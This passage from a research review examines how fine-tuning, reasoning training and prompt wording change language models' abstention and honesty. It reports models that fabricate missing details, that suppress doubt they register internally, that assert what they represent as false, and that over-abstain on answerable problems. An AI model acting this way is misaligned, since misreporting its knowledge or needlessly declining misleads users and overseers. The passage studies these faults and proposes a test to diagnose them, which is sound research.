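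Shi and colleagues also report that the model's honesty recovered substantially after just 60 steps of training on examples that included refusals. But its scores on false-premise questions suggest that it mostly learned to refuse more often, rather than to report what it knows more accurately. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.5 to 68.6, but half of these questions are unanswerable, so a model that refused every question would score 66.7. The gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions also shrank, from 23.3 to 20.9 points.

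Their own repair method gives better evidence. It finds the weights that matter for refusals but not for HotpotQA, restores their pre-fine-tuning values, and adjusts them to fit with the rest. It needs only 256 examples. Averaged over five tests, the gap between the two refusal rates grew from 31.1 to 42.6 points, and accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed. The gap grew on every test except, again, the false-premise questions.

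Detecting a false premise also differs from judging whether one knows an ordinary fact. The wording of a question can reveal a false premise, and a probe may rely on that wording. The study measured refusals but not stated confidence.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Training a model to reason at length can also make it abstain less often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions have unknown, outdated or subjective answers, rest on false premises, or lack necessary details. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

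The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models their developers had started from. Abstention on questions that called for it fell by 24% on average and got worse on every dataset, including those in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The researchers had made ordinary problems unanswerable by removing the information needed to solve them, and the reasoning models often made up the missing details.

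The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out, which suggests a fault in how they report doubt. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally register that a problem can't be solved but still don't decline to answer. But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, precision fell because the models, especially s1.1, also expressed doubts about questions they should have answered. Its developers had trained s1.1 to write "Wait" and criticize its own work, so some of this doubt may be habit.

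A system prompt that described when to decline a question made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little loss of precision. A prompt can't restore a signal that training has erased, so at least part of the signal must remain.

The effect also depends on the kind of training. In the Tülu 3 series, instruction tuning and preference training increased abstention in most situations, but abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced abstention. The model may have learned to guess in this last stage, because the training rewarded right answers without penalizing wrong ones.

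### When declining less is not worse

Some abstention has little to do with a model's knowledge. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems to mark true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of problems on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

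When the researchers removed the extra option, the models got about 66% of the problems they had declined right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered them. But guessing would get 50% right. If a model knew the answer to a share $k$ of these problems and guessed the rest, then

$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k) = 0.66,$$

so $k$ is about a third. By the same figures, the models were right on about 91% of the problems they chose to answer when "Unknown" was available. Declining therefore did carry information about which answers to trust, even though an irrelevant word could trigger it.

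Instruction tuning seems to be the main source of this habit, and it weakens in larger models. A fine-tune that removed it would lower the abstention rate and improve the model, so a lower rate alone doesn't show harm. This caveat applies most to the refusals Hu and colleagues counted, because their questions had answers and the models may have known some of them. It applies much less to SEAT and AbstentionBench, which measured abstention on questions a model should decline.

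### The missing test

Most of this evidence suggests that the model stops reporting what it knows rather than losing its sense of it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the old probes kept working after the model's refusals deteriorated. In the study by Hu and colleagues, refusals disappeared while output probabilities became more informative. Models that assert what they represent as false also have a working signal, but their answers don't follow it. Deliberate confidence training fits too, since it improves stated confidence without adding facts. The change in reporting could be quite simple, because Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, raised and lowered abstention by moving activations along a single direction. The weaker probes on NQ-Open suggest that some of the signal can be lost as well, and the overlapping activations in the SEAT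 study fit either explanation.

None of these experiments measured a probe and stated confidence together, before and after a fine-tune on an unrelated subject. Prashant and colleagues measured stated confidence before and after such fine-tunes, but they didn't examine the model's activations. A direct test could repeat their fine-tune on invented authors with these additions:

1. Before tuning, fit a probe for correctness on questions about medicine, law and general knowledge.
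2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the authors, and a matched control on facts it already knows.
3. Ask each copy new questions about medicine, law and general knowledge, and record its answers, stated confidence, refusals and activations.
4. Apply the old probe to each copy and also fit a new one, using that copy's own right and wrong answers as labels.

The results would separate faults that look the same from the outside.

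| Old probe | New probe | Stated confidence | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Ranks answers as well as before, but calibration is worse | The model overstates or understates its confidence throughout |
| Works | Works | Ranks answers worse | The report no longer follows the signal |
| Fails | Works | Ranks answers worse | The signal has moved, and the report hasn't followed it |
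| Fails | Fails | Ranks answers worse | The signal is lost |

The test would need many questions. With 1,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, chance alone could change an AUROC of 0.80 by about 0.04 between two independent tests, which is about the size of the changes on NQ-Open. It would also help to fit separate probes for correctness and stated confidence at every layer, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does with 3,000 trivia questions. If the two probes matched in the middle layers before tuning but not afterwards, researchers would know to look for the fault in those layers.
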